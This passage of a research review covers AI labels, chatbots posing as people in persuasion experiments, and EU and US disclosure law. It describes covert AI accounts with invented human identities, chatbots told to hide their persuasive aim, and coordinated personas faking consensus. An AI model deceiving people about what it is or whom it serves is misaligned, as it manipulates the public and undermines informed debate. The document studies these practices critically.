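Some results suggest a preference for human authors. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

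Gallegos and colleagues' result may not apply to accounts like those on r/changemyview, many of which argued from invented experience. The study's messages relied on evidence, whose quality doesn't depend on who presents it. If a message instead tells the story of a nurse who can't afford her rent, an AI label reveals that the nurse doesn't exist. The researchers expect that labels could do more to weaken messages that imitate human appeals. The study also used a flattering label, "expert AI model", and policies on which few people hold firm views.

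Some other studies did find that an AI label weakened a message. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which the label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. But *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a much larger body of research, 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants, which Huang and Wang pooled. They found that AI and human sources had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI sources were less effective at changing what people intended to do.

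Labels seem to matter more for images than for written arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labelling an AI-generated image in a social media post reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and made people slightly less willing to share the post. One likely reason is that an image can serve as evidence that something happened, and the label removes that evidence, whereas an argument about drug prices doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

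### When people think they are talking to a person

In three experiments, a chatbot tried to argue participants out of a false or poorly supported belief, and the researchers led some participants to think the chatbot was a person.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) introduced GPT-4o to some of their 955 participants as an AI and to others as an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in other unsupported beliefs fell by about 5. Introducing the model as an AI rather than an expert made no significant difference to these reductions, and neither did giving it a more human style.

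The researchers never explicitly said that the "expert" was human. In comments at the end, 45 percent of the people in that group clearly described a person, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Still, the experiment would be a stronger test of a false human identity if everyone had believed it.

*Artificial Influence?* (2025), a study co-written by Natasha Goel of the University of Toronto, had 1,690 Americans talk to ChatGPT, which was introduced as itself, as an expert on the topic, or as another survey respondent who disagreed with them. ChatGPT was no more persuasive under its own name than as a fellow respondent, but it was more persuasive as an expert. This suggests that people responded more to the claimed expertise than to the belief that the speaker was human. A covert account that posed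 as a housing economist might therefore gain more from its false identity than one that posed as an ordinary tenant.

Goel (2025) warns in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that if public trust in AI declined, people would have a reason to put human names on AI-written content to keep its influence.

The third experiment found a large effect. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States and Britain who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with them, introduced either as an AI or as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human identities convincing, the researchers invented backstories, delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during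 office hours.

Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were debating a person. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would find it easier to back down in front of a machine. But participants rated the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom to decide.

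The size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people from the human group who doubted that their partner was human, and kept about 180. Those who remained may have been more trusting, and the AI group was not screened this way. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would reduce the human group's average to about 9 points and the gap to less than 2. If they had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, the gap would still be about 4 points.

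Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. People may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and they may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

These experiments resemble a covert account more closely than a labelled chatbot does, but they compare people who believed different things from the start, so they do not show what happens when someone learns that the "person" who persuaded them was a program. Ballot and colleagues told participants the truth only after the final question about their beliefs, so they could not observe whether anyone changed back.

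### A bot in a group discussion

A bot can also influence a discussion without arguing for one side. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built one to supply arguments that a group had missed. They compiled a list of arguments about using AI in healthcare by asking 66 European experts. Groups of four or five people then discussed the subject in a chatroom for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list, and the bot posted a missing argument, beginning with "Have you considered".

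The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, and gave the bot different names. Only the second experiment included names that identified it as an AI:

| Bot's name in the chat | Distinct arguments per group, first experiment | Distinct arguments per group, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
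| Alex (AI Participant) | – | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | – | 16.6 |

In the main analysis, which counted each participant's arguments, the bot had a positive overall effect in both experiments. It helped both times as a moderator, and it also helped as a declared AI moderator. It helped as an ordinary participant only in the first experiment. Adding "AI" to either name made no statistically significant difference, although the second experiment could have missed a modest one.

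In the second experiment, participants felt they had less opportunity to contribute when the bot was present, whatever its name. In three of the four bot conditions, they also rated the discussion as less representative of different views, although it contained more arguments.

The findings support declared bots that broaden a discussion, but they provide little evidence about bots that campaign. Alex offered arguments on both sides and did not answer objections. The housing bot from the earlier example would argue for apartments every time, so a group might react to it differently.

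### Identity against intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared identity and intent disclosure in one experiment. They ran it in late July 2026, the week before Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to require that people be told they are talking to an AI.

The 1,500 participants, all UK adults, each gave their opinion on one of 60 policies. They then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and gave their opinion again. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, with instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

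The chatbot was the same for everyone and had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen:

| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| Identity disclosure | A card and a permanent banner saying that this was an AI chatbot | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent disclosure | The same, plus the chatbot's goal, method and instructions | 6.3 points |

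The intent card told participants that the chatbot would try to make them support the policy, and it quoted the chatbot's instructions not to admit this. The views of people who saw the card changed about half as much as those of the other participants. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

People who saw a disclosure also thought of more counterarguments, found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, and judged the campaign's methods less acceptable. They were more willing to see the campaign penalised but not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so leaving early does not explain their smaller shift.

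An average shift of 6.3 points is still substantial for people who had just read the chatbot's instructions. Knowing the instructions made them harder to persuade, but many found the chatbot's arguments convincing anyway.

The researchers chose these policies because an earlier study had found AI persuasive on them, so the shifts would probably be smaller on an average political question. Participants also had to complete two rounds, whereas on a real platform an intent label might lead people to ignore the account altogether, much as many Bluesky users blocked an AI account before seeing it post.

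Intent disclosure also depends on an honest operator. The group behind the housing bot could write "This account explains housing policy" in its profile instead of "This account argues for more apartments near stations". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

#### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The AI label had no significant effect, but that alone would not show that it made no difference. In an ordinary significance test, a result is significant if the data would be unlikely when the true effect is zero. A small study can easily miss that threshold even when the effect is large. For example, if a study of 60 people found that a label cut persuasion by 5 points, give or take 9, the result would not be significant, even though the label might have removed the whole effect of the conversation.

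Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore ran an equivalence test, which can rule out effects above a certain size. Before collecting data, they set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction. They then tested separately whether the label could have reduced or increased persuasion by at least that much, and the data ruled out both.

After adjusting for participants' starting opinions and the policy they discussed, the researchers estimated that the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies between −3.7 and 3.7, the range they had set for treating the two conditions as equivalent. The label may still have reduced persuasion by 1 or 2 points, but its effect was clearly much smaller than that of the intent disclosure, which reduced the shift by almost 7 points.

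Gallegos and colleagues did not set such a limit in advance, but their interval for the difference between the AI label and no label would also fit within 3.7 points. Together, the two studies are good evidence that an AI label does little to weaken a factual argument on a policy question, at least among online survey participants.

#### They already knew

The experiment's main limit is that almost nobody needed the label to tell that they were talking to an AI. When asked whom they had talked to, 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group said an AI chatbot, including the group that had seen no disclosure. In that group, 29.5 percent remembered an AI label that had not been there.

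The result therefore shows what happens when a platform or campaign tells people something they already know, but not what would happen if X or Reddit revealed that a language model was running an account that readers of a political thread had taken for a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their findings don't settle whether labels are useful in feeds, where people may not know who or what produced a post.

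If a covert account were unmasked, readers would learn that it was run by an AI, that it had been falsely presented as a person, and perhaps that someone was using it for a campaign. Any change in their opinions could come from the deception or the hidden campaign rather than a dislike of AI. An experiment would need to separate these causes, for example by comparing an account revealed to be an AI with one revealed to be a paid human campaigner.

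### What a warning has to say

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent card contained several pieces of information, so their experiment cannot show which one mattered. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a more general warning. They told people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively, but not what the chatbot in front of them would argue.

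In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 60 percent). The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

In the second experiment, some participants received the general warning and also learned which position the chatbot would argue for. This reduced the change in their views by 3.50 points compared with no warning, while the general warning alone reduced it by 3.23. The difference was far from significant, but both estimates were imprecise, so the extra information could still have had a moderate effect. A general reminder that an AI may be trying to persuade users seems to provide much of the benefit, and a platform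 could display one without knowing each bot's instructions.

In the two experiments in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, with 1,223 participants in total, a warning reduced trust in AI-generated information but did not reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Correcting the article's claims did. Participants read an article rather than talking to a chatbot, and the researchers measured how false information affected their reasoning, not whether their political attitudes changed. A factual correction may therefore help more than a warning about AI when a covert account spreads a false claim.

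#### Warnings of political bias

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned people about GPT-4.1's political leaning. Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model tried to correct that belief over three rounds.

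Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump for Democrats or Nancy Pelosi for Republicans.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw the stronger warning. The stronger warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 percent, and the milder one reduced it by 23 percent. Among people who had firmly held the belief, 34.4 percent completely abandoned it without a warning, compared with 22.1 percent with the stronger warning. Both warnings reduced persuasion more than a message saying that models have biases in no particular direction and that AI companies try to correct them.

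The model was arguing for the view that most economists hold, so the warnings helped people keep mistaken beliefs. Democrats and Republicans read opposite claims about the same model, and the two groups' responses did not differ significantly. A warning of bias can therefore reduce persuasion whether or not it is accurate. Opponents of the housing bot could make it less persuasive by calling it a tool of the other party, even if its figures were correct.

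### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on a theory of advertising to explain why people would resist an AI used to persuade them, but not an AI as such. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argue that consumers learn over time what sellers want and which tactics they use, and that this knowledge helps them cope with persuasion attempts. For example, a shopper who recognises "only two left" as a sales tactic may check another shop before buying.

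On this theory, an AI label does little because it identifies the speaker but not the speaker's aim. Disclosing that aim should help mainly when people don't already know it.

The results fit this pattern fairly well. After the chat, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants how far they had recognised it as an attempt to persuade them. Intent disclosure raised their ratings by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale compared with the AI label alone, while the AI label did not raise them. Participants who saw the intent disclosure also reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads.

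DiGiuseppe and Robison found similar behaviour in what people wrote. They had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. After the stronger bias warning, people wrote and argued more, with little sign that they had stopped listening. The researchers attribute this to party loyalty, which could make people respond this way even if they didn't recognise the model's tactics.

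Neither study proves that recognising the persuasion attempt caused the resistance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguments after asking for the final opinion, so people who had not been convinced may have remembered being more critical than they were. People who have just read that a chatbot wants to change their opinion may also be reluctant to admit it succeeded. Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment only partly addresses this reluctance. Its measure of opinion included a choice about which charity should receive a $100 donation, but averaged that choice with four ordinary survey questions.

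People can also recognise an attempt to persuade them and still be persuaded. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* compared a chatbot that quietly argued about universal basic income with a single, openly persuasive conversation. Participants in the open conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on whether it was trying to persuade them than people rated a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The open chatbot was still far more persuasive than the hidden one.

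The hidden version was weaker partly because it had to be discreet. Four in ten participants never encountered its argument, and when the argument did appear, it typically took up only 54 words, compared with 212 in the open version. Users still noticed the attempt to persuade them slightly more often than chance would explain, and were less willing to keep using the chatbot.

A covert AI account can argue openly for a position in a political thread without standing out, because everyone there is arguing for something. It needs to hide only that it is a machine and who gave it instructions. By contrast, people would notice if a chatbot they use for recipes and travel plans kept bringing up basic income.

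## What the law requires to be disclosed

Two laws deal directly with bots that pose as people. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI on almost any subject, but its main duty falls on the system's builder, who may not be running the account. California's bot law, passed in 2018, applies to the person running the account, but only if they use deception to influence a sale or a vote in an election. Both laws concern identity disclosure rather than intent disclosure, although identity labels barely changed how persuasive messages were in the experiments described above.

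### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission explained how it interprets the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published two weeks earlier. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

The act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A group that builds a bot and then runs it is both. Three parts of Article 50 matter for political accounts:

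| Part | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design interactive AI so that people learn they are dealing with an AI |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest |

Article 50(1) covers systems that exchange messages directly with people, whoever starts the conversation. The Commission lists "AI bots on social networks and media" among its examples. A bot that publishes posts but cannot reply to anyone would probably fall outside Article 50(1), though its posts might still need a label under Article 50(4).

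People must receive a clear notice that they are dealing with an AI by the time they first interact with it. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the account an "assistant" or mentioning that it uses a language model. One prominent notice is usually sufficient, but the system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

A bot that replies in public threads continually reaches new people, many of whom never open its profile. A label shown only on the profile may therefore not meet the disclosure requirement, because the Commission rejects notices that people can easily miss in normal use. Another weakness of X's "Automated" label is that it doesn't mention AI.

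The Commission expects more of AI agents, which should disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. Developers often can't know in advance whether an agent will talk to strangers. When they can't, they should design it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. A personal agent that answered a political post would then have to name its owner, but would not have to reveal the owner's instructions.

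#### When the AI is obvious

Providers need not tell people they are interacting with an AI if this would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission reads this exception as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left". Providers cannot rely on people generally knowing that bots exist. A coding assistant available only to professional programmers can qualify, but a chatbot on an online platform cannot if users may mistake its replies for a person's.

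An AI-driven account in a political thread would hardly ever qualify for the exception, and a human profile picture would make it even less likely to. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment comes closer, since nearly everyone recognised it as an AI without a label. But a provider that offered the same chatbot to the general public could not rely on the exception if children or other vulnerable users might be less sure that it was an AI.

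#### AI text on matters of public interest

Article 50(4) has a separate rule for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, so a public Reddit comment would normally qualify, but a message in a small private group would not. The Commission says informing the public includes communicating opinions as well as facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services and local decisions. An AI-written comment arguing for apartments near train stations would therefore probably need a label, though a comment that said only "Vote yes!" might be too short to count.

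The deployer can leave out the label if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must check the substance, including the facts. A grammar check or a quick approval is not enough, and the exception lapses if an AI makes substantive changes after the review. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find.

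A campaign that openly runs an account could publish AI-written arguments without an AI label, provided someone properly checked each one. A covert persona could hardly use this exception, because naming the person responsible would expose it.

#### Delays and the code of practice

The AI Omnibus, an EU amending law, gave providers of systems on the market before August 2, 2026, until December 2, 2026, to meet the marking duty in Article 50(2). Article 50's duties to tell people when they are interacting with AI and to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest began in August as planned.

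A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 sets out ways to comply with the marking and labelling duties. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate. Companies that follow it can demonstrate compliance more easily, while others have to explain what they do instead. The code does not cover Article 50(1), so developers of bots that talk to people have only the non-binding guidelines for guidance.

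### A campaign volunteer with an AI persona

Suppose a volunteer in an EU country supports a council candidate by running an X account as "Marta", an invented nurse, and uses a general-purpose AI model to write the posts. Whether anyone must tell readers that Marta is an AI depends on how the volunteer set up the account.

| How the volunteer runs Marta | Provider | Does Article 50(1) require a notice to readers? |
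|---|---|---|
| Pastes in answers from a chatbot | The chatbot company | No |
| Writes a program that sends posts to a model and publishes its replies | Probably the volunteer | Yes |
| Uses a ready-made agent | The company that supplies the agent | Yes, built into the agent |

If the volunteer pastes in the text, the chatbot interacts with the volunteer, not with Marta's readers. The European Commission excludes cases where another person passes on an AI's output from the disclosure duty. But the volunteer could not avoid the duty just by adding an "approve" button to an automated account. Humans would have to review the replies properly and send them as the main participants in the conversation.

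If the volunteer writes the program, the company behind the model is probably not the provider of the finished bot. Article 50 applies to AI systems and does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, although the Commission encourages model companies to help the people who build on their models. Using a free, open model makes no difference, because the act's open-source exemption does not extend to Article 50.

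The volunteer's false name complicates this case because a provider puts a system into service under its own name or trademark, and the volunteer uses Marta to keep their own name hidden. The guidelines do not address anonymous providers. The wording leaves room to argue that people can escape the transparency duty by hiding who they are, though that would be a strange result.

Article 50(1) requires the supplier of a ready-made agent to design it to disclose that it is an AI, so the supplier may have broken the law if the agent poses as a nurse when told to. The article places no duty on the volunteer who gave that instruction. The volunteer might become a provider by modifying the system enough, but writing instructions for a persona is a much smaller change than the Commission's example, in which a company retrains an existing system and releases it under its own name.

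#### The volunteer or the campaign as deployer

The labelling duty for public-interest text could apply to all three versions of Marta, but only if somebody counts as a deployer. The act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission says this exemption covers individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. A volunteer who invented Marta alone, unpaid and out of conviction would probably be exempt.

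If the volunteer was working for a campaign organisation acting in a professional capacity, the organisation would be the deployer. It would have to label Marta's posts or meet the conditions for human review and editorial responsibility. The case is harder if the volunteer was an unpaid member of the campaign who created Marta without asking. Political work for a candidate may not be "purely personal", yet the campaign never decided to use the AI.

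The personal exemption covers only deployers. A volunteer who counted as the provider of a home-made bot would still have to make it disclose that it was an AI, even when acting alone. A hobbyist who automates Marta may therefore have a legal duty that doesn't apply to someone who pastes the same arguments by hand.

Marta's profile picture could need a label too. The Commission interprets "deepfake" to include a realistic image of a person who does not exist but plausibly could. If the campaign is the deployer and an AI generated Marta's face, the campaign would probably have to disclose that, whoever wrote her posts.

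The act also excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. In the Commission's example, researchers who build a speaking AI to test whether people can tell it from a human need not disclose that it is an AI. The exclusion might cover an experiment like the University of Zurich team's on r/changemyview. Such researchers would still have to follow research ethics standards and data protection law.

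### California's bot law

The California Legislature's *Bots* (2018) took effect in July 2019 as sections 17940 to 17942 of the state's Business and Professions Code. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The definition does not mention AI, so it also covers accounts run by simple scripts.

Someone who uses a bot breaks the law only if all of these are true:

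- The bot communicates or interacts online with a person in California.
- The user of the bot intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Clear and conspicuous disclosure that the account is a bot removes liability. The ban applies on any public website or app, however small.

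If the volunteer ran Marta in California and pasted in each comment by hand, Marta would probably not count as a bot, because a person would have chosen and posted everything. A fully automated Marta that urged people to vote for the candidate would come much closer to breaking the law. If Marta instead asked residents to email the council before it voted on a housing plan, the election clause would probably not apply, because a council vote is not an election. Most political argument on social media has even less to do with elections.

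Deception about content could be the hardest element to prove. If Marta's figures on rents were all correct, the volunteer could argue that the deception was only about who was speaking. A prosecutor might reply that "as a nurse, I can't afford to live here" is itself a false statement. This argument would be stronger against invented life stories like those on r/changemyview than against a bot that merely lets people assume it is human.

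#### No duty on platforms

The law states that it imposes no duty on service providers of online platforms. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), an earlier version would have required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly, and send regular reports to the state's attorney general. That version also applied to misleading bots on any subject, not just sales and elections.

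#### The failed attempt to widen the law

In 2025, Assembly member Lori Wilson proposed removing most of these limits with a bill, AB 410. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025), anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed it was a bot in its first message to each person, answered truthfully when asked, and never tried to mislead anyone about what it was. The bill redefined a bot as an account or application that posts mainly AI-generated output and that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Each violation would have cost $1,000.

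The bill would have covered Marta if she were automated, whatever she argued about and even if no one could prove an intent to deceive. A person who reviewed and posted AI text would have been exempt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) explains that the bill's author had agreed to exempt bots with some human oversight, partly because of a concern about how the bill defined bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had also raised free-speech objections.

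AB 410 would also have repealed the sentence protecting platforms. The Assembly committee understood the repeal to mean that platforms would have to disclose bots they used themselves, but it did not describe any duty to find bots run by others.

Microsoft supported the bill, and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025. A Senate committee held it back on August 29. LegiScan's *Bots* (2025), a legislative tracking page, lists no later action, so the 2018 wording still applies.

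### Other American laws

California has since regulated other uses of chatbots. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) describes a law, enacted that September, that bars businesses with annual revenue above $500 million from passing off a customer service chatbot as a human. Another law requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, to disclose that the chatbots are artificial if users could reasonably be misled. Neither law applies to an ordinary account that argues about politics.

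New Jersey also has a bot law. *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), an overview by the law firm Cooley, describes it as prohibiting people from using undisclosed bots to knowingly deceive consumers in online commercial transactions. By that description, the law could apply to an account that sold campaign merchandise, but not to one that only argued for a candidate. Cooley adds that state attorneys general may treat undisclosed bots as a breach of general consumer protection law, which is more useful against a company deceiving its customers than against an account that sells nothing.

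### Political advertising and large platforms in the EU

Two other EU laws fill some of the gaps in Article 50. One is Regulation 2024/900, which governs political advertising. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarise, political advertisements must be identifiable as such and name their sponsor. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also tell them the main criteria and the logic behind the selection.

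If a party paid to promote one of Marta's posts as an advertisement, readers should learn under the regulation who paid for it, which an AI label alone would not tell them. But the regulation does not govern AI chatbots as such, and an unpaid reply in a thread looks very different from an ordinary advertisement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the regulation as a model for future AI rules because it requires disclosure of who is trying to persuade people and how that audience was selected.

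The Digital Services Act regulates platforms, and its strictest rules apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including risks to elections and public debate. Networks of covert AI accounts could be such a risk, but the act gives platforms considerable freedom in how to respond. They might label automated accounts, remove them, or ask users of suspicious accounts to verify that they are human.

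One measure the act lists is prominently marking realistic but false images, audio and video, whether or not AI made them. The European Commission's description of this measure does not include text, so the marks could help users recognise that Marta's face is generated, but not that her opinions are. The machine-readable marks that Article 50(2) requires may help platforms find AI-written text.

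### Who is responsible and who enforces the rules

The laws divide responsibility for an AI-driven account as follows:

| Law | Person or group running the account | Company supplying the AI | Platform hosting the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Must label deepfakes and public-interest text if it is a deployer, and build in a notice if it is also the provider | Must build notices into interactive systems and mark their output | No duty for other people's posts |
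| California's bot law | Must not use a bot to deceive people for a sale or a vote | No duty unless it uses the bot itself | No duty as a service provider |
| Digital Services Act | No specific duty to disclose a bot | No specific duty to disclose a bot | Must assess and reduce systemic risks if it is very large |

A platform that runs its own AI has additional duties. For example, X's Grok answers users directly, so whoever counts as its provider must make sure people in the EU know it is an AI. When a platform only hosts other people's bots, the Commission encourages it to preserve their labels but cannot require this under Article 50.

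National market surveillance authorities, which also check that products comply with EU rules, enforce most of Article 50. The EU's AI Office supervises systems, such as chatbots, that run on their maker's own general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, so a Reddit user could report a covert account. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

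Such fines give large AI companies a strong reason to build disclosure into their products, but they are much less of a threat to an operator the authorities cannot identify. A user who complains about Marta knows only her invented name, and the authorities would probably need the platform's login data to find the volunteer. Article 50 can apply to operators outside the EU who direct posts at people inside it, but an authority would struggle to collect a fine from a state-backed group in Iran. By early December 2026, Article 50 had applied for only four months, too short to show how authorities will treat political accounts.

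California's bot law does not name an enforcer or set a penalty. ABTL (2019), a publication for business trial lawyers, noted that it also does not say whether a person misled by a bot can sue. Perkins Coie (2019), a law firm, concluded that private individuals cannot sue under the bot law itself, but that the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. That law covers business conduct, so it may be hard to apply to an unpaid political volunteer. The bot law has been in force for more than seven years, and nobody appears to have reported California enforcing its election clause against a social media bot, although an investigation that ended privately might leave no public record.

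## The arguments for and against telling users

The two bot laws described above deal with whether an account says it is a bot. Debates about disclosure often run that question together with two others:

1. May an AI take part in the discussion at all?
2. If it may, must the account say that it is an AI?
3. Must it also say who runs it and what they want to achieve?

Whether platforms should allow bots, whether bots should identify themselves, and whether their sponsors should be named are separate questions. Hacker News bans generated comments, so a bot's comments break its rules even if the bot discloses what it is. Article 50 of the EU AI Act lets platforms decide whether to admit bots, but requires many of those they admit to be identified as AI. The EU's political advertising rules require the sponsor's name whether a person or a model wrote the advertisement. Someone could consistently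 welcome political bots, insist on knowing who pays for them, and not care what software wrote the posts.

### Whether anyone can change the speaker's mind

The historian Yuval Noah Harari complains in Ynetnews' *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* that it is "utterly pointless" to try to change a bot's declared opinions, while the bot can hone its messages until they influence us. As an argument for disclosure, this becomes:

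1. People argue about politics partly to change the other person's mind.
2. An operator sets an AI account's opinions, so arguing with the account will not change them.
3. People who don't know this cannot judge whether the argument is worth their time.
4. The account should therefore tell them that it is an AI.

Many people are as hard to persuade as an AI account. A paid campaigner won't change sides because of a good reply, and nobody expects stubborn relatives to label themselves. People who reply in public may also be writing for onlookers, who can still change their minds. But people roughly know what to expect from campaigners and relatives, whereas someone arguing with a covert AI account is mistaken about what kind of exchange it is.

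When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed an early version of California's bot bill, it sympathised with people who want to know whether they are talking to a bot, but argued that mistaking a bot for a person does not by itself justify a government mandate. It accepted that lawmakers might need to require labels on bots that try to win votes, especially at a scale human-run accounts could not match. The EFF objects to a legal duty, but an operator can owe readers honesty even where the state has no good reason to enforce it.

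In experiments, AI labels barely changed how persuasive messages were. This counts heavily against relying on identity labels alone to protect people from influence, but it doesn't matter if the reason for disclosure is that people are entitled to the truth as a matter of respect. Summerfield and colleagues (2026) give other protective reasons for disclosure. People who don't realise they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information, trust its advice too much or fall for fraud. These dangers are greater in private conversations than in public threads.

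### Apparent majorities

A second argument for disclosure concerns the number of speakers:

1. People treat the number of others who hold a view as evidence of what the public thinks.
2. One operator with many AI personas can make a rare view look common.
3. Readers cannot allow for this if the personas pass as independent people.
4. The accounts should therefore disclose what they are.

*AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the Max Planck Society's summary of an article in the journal *Science*, says the main danger of coordinated AI personas is "synthetic consensus", an illusion of agreement that can shift opinions and norms. Vică and colleagues call such illusions "synthetic majorities" and argue that they distort the signals on which democratic legitimacy depends. They call the digital agents that create these illusions "avatarobots". These agents resemble humans and operate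 at least partly without continuous human control.

Readers are misled about how many independent people hold the view, and an AI label addresses this problem only indirectly. Paid commenters could create the same false impression without any AI, and 500 labelled agents might represent 500 real opinions if each had a different owner. This is therefore a stronger argument for disclosing who runs an account than for disclosing that it is an AI.

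Labels also do little to stop automated accounts from distorting measures of popularity. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) point out that openly automated accounts could still inflate a politician's following or push a topic into the trending list, because readers see the total and rarely check which accounts it includes. The *Science* article proposes detecting statistically unlikely agreement and reducing the rewards for fake engagement, and a platform can do both without asking accounts to disclose that they are automated.

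### Someone to answer for the words

Deb Roy, who directs the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, argues that someone should be "answerable" for every piece of text in public life, whatever its origin. The argument runs as follows:

1. Public statements can mislead and injure people, so somebody must be there to defend, correct or take the blame for them.
2. A language model cannot do this, because it has no reputation or property to lose.
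3. A person should therefore stand behind every AI-written statement.

In *Words Without Consequence*, Roy (2026) warns that people are learning to accept "words without ownership and meaning without accountability". In *Q&A*, an interview with Roy, Dizikes (2026) gives the example of public consultations, in which officials may receive realistic comments with no person behind them. Roy does not want to exclude AI. The MIT centre uses it to find themes in group discussions, but participants can check and override the results at each key step.

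Anonymous humans are not publicly answerable either, but a court or platform can often trace them, and they know what they wrote. A modest version of Roy's principle would require operators to be traceable when necessary but would not require their names on the profile. An AI label alone does not meet even this version, because it identifies no one.

Vică and colleagues include responsibility in their Principle of Accountable Free Expression, which they developed for virtual reality. It has three criteria:

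| Criterion | What it protects | Applied to the housing bot |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Responsibility for speech | The campaign group openly accepts responsibility for the bot's posts |
| Non-domination | Insulation from economic domination | Money does not let the group drown out its opponents |
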